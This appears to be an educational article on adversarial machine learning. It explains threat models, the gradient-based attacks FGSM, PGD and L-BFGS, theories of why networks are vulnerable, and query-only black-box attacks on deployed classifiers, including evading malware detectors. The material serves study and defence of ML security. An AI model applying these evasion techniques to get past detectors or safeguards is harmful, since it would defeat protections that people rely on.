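# Adversarial Robustness and the Security of Deployed Machine Learning Models

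## Trained models and the attackers they face

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Spammers reword their messages to get past mail filters, malware authors rework their programs to get past virus scanners, and some chatbot users look for phrasings that get round the developer's rules. The study of such attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters with a few careful changes to emails that people could still read easily. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. It sorts the known attacks by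 the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The field covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these models. Breaking into the server a model runs on is ordinary hacking, which NIST leaves to conventional cybersecurity. To understand the attacks the field covers, it helps to know first how a model is trained on data.

### How training sets the parameters

An image classifier is a program that receives a photograph and outputs the name of what is in it. Engineers can write rules for sorting a list of numbers, but they have no obvious way to write rules for recognising a cat, so they fit the program to examples instead. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) teach this method to Stanford students using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and ship, with 50,000 images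 for training and 10,000 for testing.

The program receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255, of 32 × 32 pixels. In the simplest classifier, every class has its own 3,072 weights and a constant called the bias. To score a class, the program multiplies each number in the image by the matching weight, adds up the results, and adds the bias. It then picks the class with the highest score. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. With ten classes there are 30,730 of them, and the model consists only of these parameters and the procedure for multiplying and adding.

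Li and colleagues simplify this to an image of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same calculation with the weights and biases for the other two classes gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". The slide prints 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the bias. The model answers "dog" because that score is the highest, so its parameters are bad if the picture shows a cat.

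The loss function measures how bad the model's scores are for an example. A common loss function converts the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and then takes the negative natural logarithm of the right class's probability. Suppose the right class scores 3.2 and two wrong ones score 5.1 and −1.7. The right class then gets a probability of about 13%, and the loss is 2.04. If its probability were 99%, the loss would be 0.01. The loss for a whole training set is the average over its examples.

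Training is the search for parameters that make the loss small. *Regularization and Optimization* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose loss is 1.25347. Raising the first weight by 0.0001 lowers the loss to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5. Raising the second weight by the same amount instead increases the loss slightly, a slope of 0.6. Raising the third makes no difference. The list of all these slopes, one per parameter, is the gradient. In practice, training programs use calculus to compute every slope at once, which neural networks do with an algorithm called backpropagation. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, typically using 32, 64 or 128 images per step, and repeats.

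Training works the same way for a deep neural network, which stacks many layers of multiplication and addition with simple non-linear functions in between. The best classifiers now label about 99.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

The same calculus used to adjust a model's parameters during training can also, with the parameters held fixed, give the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel of the image. An attacker can use those slopes to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss. This is one way to build adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

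### What changes at deployment

Once a model does well enough on its tests, engineers usually freeze its parameters and deploy it, meaning they put it into service. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference. Goodfellow (2019) explains in *A Research Agenda* that engineers freeze models because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model, so thoroughly checking one fixed version is safer than trusting one that keeps changing. The exceptions include what Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls "dynamic" models, which operators retrain frequently or even continuously, blurring the line between training and use.

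The other change is in who supplies the data. During training, developers choose the examples, each with its correct label, but during inference the inputs are unlabeled and often come from strangers.

Nearly all of machine learning relies on the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. An attacker can violate both parts of this assumption, since their inputs need not resemble the training data and each input can depend on the result of the previous one.

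### Why test accuracy says little about security

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. It estimates how often the model will be right on inputs drawn at random, which is useful if the model's inputs in deployment are drawn that way.

A virus scanner that misses 1 malicious file in 1,000 will let through about 100 of 100,000 malicious files chosen at random. An attacker who can send files and see the verdicts can instead try variants until one passes, then send that same file every time. The search takes 1,000 tries on average, so about 99,000 of the attacker's 100,000 files get through. The failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 99%, even though the scanner hasn't changed. If the scanner missed only 1 file in 10,000, the search would take ten times as long, but about 90,000 files would still get through.

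Goodfellow calculates the error rate when an attacker finds one mistake and repeats it. If a classifier has error rate *r* and the attacker may send *m* inputs, the error rate under this attack is roughly (*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*, which approaches 100% as *m* grows, for any *r* above zero. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% error, the attacker needs about 50 images to find a mistake and can then repeat it for the rest of 10,000, for a total error of 99.51%. To hold that total to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000, and Goodfellow doubts that many tasks permit a rate that low. Adding randomness to the model's answers is only a limited defense, because if the model is wrong more often than right on even one input, the attacker can keep sending that input and hold the error above 50%.

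Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already named this the test set attack in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and they observe that it takes no expertise. Their example is a phone app that judges whether a photo contains a hot dog. Users with presumably no special training in machine learning fooled it for fun, in one case with a traffic cone. The paper also notes that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can beat them. These companies therefore use the detectors where attackers have little to gain by trying, or to sort files for human experts.

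The attack requires repeated tries with little risk or effort, and not every attacker can make them. Goodfellow imagines a guarded building with face recognition at the door. Someone who wears patterned glasses designed to fool the camera risks arrest at each failure, so a low average error deters attackers. If the same product is on open sale, however, attackers can buy a copy, test glasses at home, and arrive with a pair that works. A detector of fake images is even more vulnerable. Anyone can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes, and that fake then circulates with the detector's approval, which makes it more believable than if there had been no detector.

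More random testing is also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they will rarely distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a deliberate search for failures can. This is a reason to consider attacks even when no attacker is expected, because a system that a capable adversary cannot make misbehave probably won't misbehave by chance.

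Researchers therefore attack models as part of testing them. Usually, an algorithm alters each test image within a fixed limit, and researchers measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. This is a much harsher test than plain accuracy, but Goodfellow points out that it is still partly an average, because the algorithm looks for the worst alteration to each image while the images themselves are chosen at random. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) similarly objects that a figure of 90% does not show which inputs are easiest to attack, and an attacker free to choose any input would use those.

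### The threat model

Whether the scanner's 0.1% or its 99% is the relevant figure depends on the attacker, so anyone who calls a model secure has to give a threat model, which specifies the attacker it is secure against. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates for attackers with different capabilities or goals.

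The NIST taxonomy of attackers' goals starts with the kinds of harm that security engineers have long distinguished. An integrity violation makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the attacker wants, as when the scanner passes a virus. Biggio and Roli add that the system keeps working normally for everyone else, which helps explain why such attacks are hard to notice. An availability breakdown denies other users "timely and reliable access" to the service. The attacker might corrupt the training data until the model is useless, or send queries that use unusual amounts of time and energy. A privacy compromise is the "unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information", such as the model's parameters or a medical record from its training data. Traditional cybersecurity calls the property at stake confidentiality, but NIST uses "privacy"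 because researchers in the field tend to use that word for both kinds of leak.

NIST has a further category, misuse, for generative AI models, which produce text or images. In a 2025 slide presentation, Vassilev defines misuse as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use.

Attackers' goals also differ in how specific the error must be. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. A malware author benefits only if the model classifies a malicious file as harmless.

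Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture, and can compute gradients as the developers did. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a "no-box" attacker, who lacks even direct access to the model.

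The term "black-box" can overstate the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker at least knows what the system is for and can guess a good deal from that. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals, and its inputs are pixels. That is enough for the attacker to collect similar pictures, train a substitute model, and practise attacks on it.

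Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, yet most evaluations of defences assume a white-box attacker, for two good reasons. First, white-box attacks are the strongest, so a defence that withstands them should also withstand weaker ones, but not vice versa. Second, Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, requires a design to stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues do allow a defender to keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, provided the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

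That leaves access, or in NIST's word capabilities. The taxonomy lists six.

| NIST's term | What it means | With the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training examples | Slipping doctored photographs in among the 50,000 |
| Model control | The attacker changes the parameters | Altering some of the 30,730 weights and biases |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Retouching a photograph before the model classifies it |
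| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels on training examples | Doctoring a cat photograph that keeps the label "cat" |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning algorithm's code or a library it relies on | Tampering with the random number generator |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and receives predictions | Sending photographs and noting the answers |

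Label limit is a restriction on the attacker, but NIST lists it here. The task also limits what an attacker can do within each of these. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way, as long as it still does its damage. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because the viewers also want the stream to get past the copyright filter.

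Whatever their goal, attackers can act either during training or during use, a division researchers have used since 2006. Poisoning attacks change the model itself by corrupting its data or parameters during training. Attacks during use leave the model unchanged and exploit its inputs and outputs.

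## Adversarial examples: small changes that make a model err

Attackers usually build an adversarial example by slightly changing an input that the model gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes too small for people to notice could switch a good image classifier's answer to almost any chosen label.

### Two forms of the definition

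Write an image as a list *x* of numbers between 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the label that the classifier outputs for it. Choose some wrong label *l*. The smallest change *r* that produces this label is the solution of

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every entry of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the length of *r*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition keeps *x* + *r* a valid image. The image *x* + *r* is then the closest one to *x* that the classifier labels *l*.

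The other form of the definition fixes the size of the change in advance. The attacker gets a perturbation budget ε and looks for the change δ that does the most damage within it:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where *L* is the loss function from training and *y* is the correct label. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.) The subscript *p* names the norm, meaning the way of measuring size. With *p* = 2 it is the length just described. With *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any single entry, so a budget of 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, lets every colour value move up or down by 8 of its 255 levels.

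The first form gives a distance for each image. The budgeted form gives a yes or no, which robust accuracy counts. Nobody can check every possible δ. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack might find a change that the tested attacks missed.

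Random noise can also make a classifier err, but far less efficiently than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

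An adversarial example starts from a familiar image with a known label and changes it without changing the correct label. Errors on unfamiliar data are a separate problem: a model trained on sunny streets may fail in fog without anyone searching for that failure. Adversarial examples also differ from images that mean nothing to people, which have no correct label. Salvatore and colleagues started from random coloured dots and adjusted them until a network gave more than 90% probability to "cat". For ordinary networks, the result still looks like random dots, so such high confidence is unjustified.

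### What the size limit stands in for

An altered input must still be the same thing to the people who use it. For images, this means that a person would give it the same label. Nobody knows how to write this condition as a formula, so researchers limit the size of the change instead. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the clearest justification for a small ε. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to a change smaller than that.

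In security work, the limit can also represent practical constraints on the attacker. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) treats distance as the effort an attacker must make, or the damage to the message that the attacker can accept. A spammer can change only so many words before the advertisement stops making sense.

The norm is an unreliable measure of how similar two images look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but can change pixels along every sharp edge by nearly the full range. Conversely, a budget of 0.5 on a black-and-white digit is only half the full range, but it lets the attacker erase the digit by turning every pixel mid-grey. No classifier could or should be robust to that. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which allows plainly visible changes but leaves the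 digits readable.

For other kinds of input, the feasibility of a change can depend more on its direction than its size. Biggio and colleagues attacked malware detectors that counted keywords in PDF files. Adding a keyword to a PDF is easy, but removing an embedded object may corrupt the file, so they did not let the attack lower any count.

### Three ways of finding one

All three methods use the slopes of the loss with respect to the input, holding the parameters fixed.

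Finding the exact closest image is generally too hard, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the strict requirement *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* with a penalty. They minimised

*c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

over all changes that leave a valid image. The first term grows with the size of the change, and the other falls as the network's probability for the target label rises. The constant *c* sets the exchange rate between them. If *c* is too large, the search hardly changes the image and the label stays put. If *c* is too small, the label changes but so does more of the image than necessary. The program therefore solves the problem for a range of values, and, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) puts it in restating the method, looks for the *c* that yields an adversarial example of minimum distance. Each solution comes from L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that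 takes many steps downhill and uses earlier slopes to estimate how the surface curves. On a bowl-shaped loss this would find the true minimum. Neural networks have more complicated loss surfaces, so the answer is approximate and an even smaller change may exist.

The search succeeded on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than 2 brightness levels out of 255. The paper shows a random selection of the altered pictures, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

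They also tested images built against one network on other networks. Two of these were small digit classifiers, one with two hidden layers of 100 units each and the other with two of 200, and neither made any mistakes on the unaltered digits. Of the examples built against the smaller network, 6.6% also fooled the larger one, and 20.3% of those built against the larger network fooled the smaller one. Random noise of standard deviation 0.1, larger than either set of adversarial changes, caused 0% error in both. The carry-over of adversarial examples from one model to another is called transfer, and it lets attackers prepare an attack on a model they cannot inspect.

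The rates were lower between networks trained on separate halves of the data, at 5.9% and 8.2%. Without any attack, the networks already misclassified about 2% of the test digits. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the rates from 5.9% to 43% and from 8.2% to 27%. So most of the minimal examples caused errors only in the network they were made for, but larger changes in the same directions caused errors in the other network much more often.

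L-BFGS is slow, since every example needs many passes through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the job to one step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

The symbol ∇ₓ*L* stands for the list of slopes, one per pixel. The method computes them all with a single use of backpropagation and keeps only their signs. It then raises each pixel by ε if the slope is positive and lowers it by ε if the slope is negative. It can ignore the sizes of the slopes because the limit is on the largest single change, so changing one pixel by ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no other change within the limit would increase it more.

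With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the same kind of step many times, and each time corrects for overshooting:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at level 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 2. After four steps upward the pixel is at 108. If the slope still points up, the projection holds it there, and if the slope has changed sign because of what happened to other pixels, it comes back down. Recomputing the slopes at every step lets the search follow a curved loss surface, where the one-step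 method must rely on the slopes at the start. (Strictly this is ascent, since the loss goes up.)

A single run can get stuck on a minor peak, so researchers often repeat it from several random starting points. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 50 steps and five restarts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that PGD is the "ultimate" attack among those that use only slopes, because experiments suggest that the loss has a "surprisingly tractable structure of local maxima". That observation comes from the networks the paper examined and doesn't rule out exceptions.

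Biggio and colleagues had developed gradient-based evasion independently and published a very similar loop in 2013. Their program changes an input in small steps to lower a classifier's score for "malicious", and projects the input back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance. They demonstrated it by altering a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it 7, then used it on PDF malware. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

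Neural networks at first seemed much more robust in these tests, largely because the attack was failing. The slope of the network's score was close to zero around most of the malicious files, so the search stopped almost at once. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search continued and the networks failed far more often.

### Many small changes in the same direction

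Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for what they found, but they suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable yet close to almost every ordinary image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this explanation is unnecessary, because even a linear classifier has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

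The four-pixel cat classifier described earlier has weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by one level and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by one level increases the cat score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8. Every pixel adds to the score because each change has the same sign as its weight.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and every input moves by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each input then adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score, and together they add 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. In a two-class classifier, this is enough to raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%.

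If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 0.015. The aligned change is 388 times this standard deviation, although no pixel moves any further. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, it would be only 55.

In general, the aligned shift is ε × (average weight size) × (number of inputs). This formula somewhat overstates the effect of image size, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. If the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, the shift grows only as fast as that square root.

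For linear models, the explanation follows from arithmetic and matches experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and the change aligned with its weights raised the error to 99%. They also argue that training on random noise does little to prevent adversarial examples, because the noise's effects mostly cancel out. In their control experiments, deeper networks trained on digits with two kinds of added noise had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

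Extending the argument to deep networks is harder. Goodfellow and colleagues note that designers deliberately build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train, and they count the success of the one-step attack as evidence for the argument. Depth can also amplify a change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could stretch a small change, and got values from 2.75 to 11. The product of these values, nearly 800,000, is an upper limit on how much the whole network could stretch a change. It doesn't show that small changes can fool the network, though a low enough limit would have ruled that out.

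Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, raise two objections to linearity as the full explanation. Some adversarial examples violate the linear approximation, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Linearity therefore seems to explain why the attacks take little computation better than it explains why models are vulnerable to them.

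If linearity causes adversarial examples, a linear model cannot be made resistant to them, because its output cannot stay constant around each training point and still differ between points. A deep network with enough hidden units can represent a function that does both, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Goodfellow and colleagues see a tension between the near-linear parts that make networks easy to train and the non-linear behaviour needed to resist attack.

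### High-dimensional geometry

Other explanations concern the space of possible inputs. When this space has many dimensions, almost every input can be close to an error even if errors are rare. For example, suppose a classifier takes sequences of 10,000 coin flips and is wrong on the 1% with the most heads, which means about 5,116 or more. About 99% of sequences have at least 4,884 heads, so turning over some 233 coins, or 2.3% of them, is enough to move any of these sequences into the error region. No other arrangement of the same 1% would make the errors harder to reach.

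If photographs were spread that evenly through the space of images, no training method could make a classifier both useful and robust unless the classifier made almost no errors. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are inevitable under various assumptions about the data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews such results for data on concentric spheres, for data spread over a cube without dense clumps, and for artificial images generated smoothly from random numbers. In some of these cases, even a perfect classifier is vulnerable. But the review also cites a result showing that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the space.

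Photographs are not spread evenly, and the changes that fool networks don't fool people, which suggests that robust classification is possible. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. Geometry makes the problem difficult, but the inevitability theorems probably don't apply to the photographs that people care about.

Salvatore and colleagues tested a geometric explanation that attributes adversarial examples to what networks learn. They collected many images that a network confidently classified as "cat", made from random dots as described above, and measured how many directions these images vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. It equals 1 if all the variation is along a single line, and 3,072 if a CIFAR-10-sized image varies equally in every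 direction. The ratio was about 10 for photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary network assigned to that class. A "cat" region that fills nearly all the available dimensions passes close to every image of a dog or aeroplane, which would explain why a small change is always enough to make the network classify one as a cat.

Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust network's regions still had about 250 dimensions, far more than the 10 of real photographs. In the classes where that network's regions had the fewest dimensions, some images generated from random noise had begun to look like horses, dogs and deer.

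This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it is partly built into the measurement. If a network is fragile, a tiny adjustment to the dots produces 90% confidence, so the collected images are still almost random and naturally vary in almost every direction. High dimension and short distance then describe nearly the same thing. No one trained these networks to reduce the dimension, which would directly test whether high dimension causes the fragility. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, training can remove the flaw only by shrinking these regions to roughly the size of human categories, and current methods are far from doing so.

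### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues propose that the networks are responding to real patterns in the images. They define a feature as any number calculated from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *g* is useful if the average of *y* · *g*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. Some features may be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether it comes from an animal's ears or from a faint pattern that people can't see.

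Their central experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such patterns. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, used PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary network would output that class, and relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, with a frog labelled "truck" and a ship labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

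In a harsher version, they relabelled each class as the next one on the list. The visible content of the pictures was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned only from that content would get almost nothing right on the test. The network trained on these pictures got 43.7% right. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, the earlier version gave 87.9% and the harsher one 64.4%. The invisible changes must have contained information about the target classes that was also present in ordinary photographs of those classes.

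They also ran the converse experiment. They took a network that had gained some robustness from training on adversarial examples and used it to build a new image for each original. Starting from an unrelated picture, they adjusted the pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The new images should therefore keep mainly the features that a robust network uses. As a control, they built another set of images the same way using an ordinary network.

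| How the network was trained | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Training on adversarial examples, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

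Changing only the data thus made an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust. As a defence, however, this method requires first training a robust network to make the data, and the network trained on that data is much less robust than the first.

The work drew several criticisms, some of which Ilyas and colleagues report themselves. Gabriel Goh found that in the randomly relabelled dataset a little information about the target class leaks through robust features. This leakage could account for a small part of the 63.3%, but not for the 43.7%, because in that version the robust features indicate the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These look like plain bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial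 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the fragile features should count as useful.

The experiment remains strong evidence for the narrower claim that many adversarial changes carry real, predictive information. It also offers a natural explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will find similar patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the consistently mislabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

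On this explanation, training can reduce the flaw, but the network has to stop using signals that help on ordinary images. As expected, accuracy in the table falls from 95.25% to 90.83%. Robust training should also need more data, because it discards information. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and robust training finds it but ordinary training doesn't.

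### Features that share neurons

Recent work studies how networks store what they have learned. Many networks have to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers in its last hidden layer. It can't give each class a direction at right angles to all the others, so the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

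The overlap means that activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, the network's reading for feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summing over every other feature *i*.

In ordinary images few features are active at once, so the extra terms stay small. But an attacker can choose which features to activate so that these terms add up, just as small pixel changes do in the linear argument. For example, fifty irrelevant features, each at strength 0.2 and each overlapping the target by 0.1, add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as the target would add if it were fully present.

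Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units. They controlled how many features a network stored by varying how rarely each feature occurred. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Training the networks on adversarial examples made them store fewer features.

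Gorton and Lewis could test only this last effect in a real image classifier, ResNet-18, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests less overlap. In another test, images altered by PGD activated about 351 features in the last stage of the classifier, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody knows how to change the overlap in a real network directly to see whether robustness follows.

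Stevinson and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. In their toy task, a network with as many dimensions as classes kept every class at right angles to the others, and all 1,000 attacks on it failed. Forcing the classes into fewer dimensions made them overlap, and the network became vulnerable. The changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical and random changes score 0. Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their features. The transfer rate was 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement and 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time.

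The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had only 2 dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The 2-dimensional version was also a poor classifier, at 58.7% accuracy against 89.3%, so the theory worked best on the network least likely to be deployed. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, produced a similar effect without a narrow layer. Strengthening it raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

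Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Arora et al. (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026) likewise caution that a formula for the attack does not show that superposition causes the weakness. The superposition explanation is also compatible with fragile features. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

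If overlap is the main cause, the remedy is to store fewer features or build larger networks. Gorton and Lewis regard this as an unavoidable trade-off, since superposition lets a network do the work of a much bigger one. The overlap explanation fits the finding in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that robust training works "provided the networks are sufficiently large". But the linear explanation also implies that networks need more hidden units, so the finding is consistent with both.

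## Attacking a deployed model through its inputs and outputs

The methods described so far calculate slopes from the model's parameters. A company that runs a classifier as an online service keeps those parameters on its own machines, so an outsider can only send inputs and read the answers. With that access, an attacker can still try to cause a wrong output, copy the model, learn about its training data, or make the service slow and expensive to run. These are all inference-time attacks because they leave the parameters unchanged, but only the first is evasion. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, which target language models, also go through the input.

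### Measuring slopes with queries

Some services return a probability for every class, some return scores for the top few, and some return only a label. An attacker who gets probabilities can measure the slopes instead of calculating them. The simplest way is to raise one colour value slightly, query the model, lower it slightly, query again, and take the difference. For an image of 299 × 299 pixels, a single gradient takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

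Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their program draws a random pattern *u*, adds a little of it to the image, subtracts the same amount from another copy, and queries the model on both. If *P* is the probability of the label the attacker wants, the estimated gradient from *m* patterns is

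(1 / 2*m*σ) Σ [*P*(*x* + σ*uᵢ*) − *P*(*x* − σ*uᵢ*)] *uᵢ*,

where σ sets how much of each pattern the program adds. Patterns that raise the probability count positively, and patterns that lower it count negatively. The program then feeds the estimate into PGD as if it were the real gradient.

An estimate from 25 patterns, or 50 queries, is very crude. The image has 268,203 colour values, so the similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.01, where 1 is identical. But the estimate points slightly uphill on average, and its errors point in random directions, so the attack makes steady progress over a few hundred steps.

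Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They let the attack change each colour value by up to 0.05 of its range, about 13 levels out of 255, and required it to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label. They also attacked the same network with some of its output hidden from the attack.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image |
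|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

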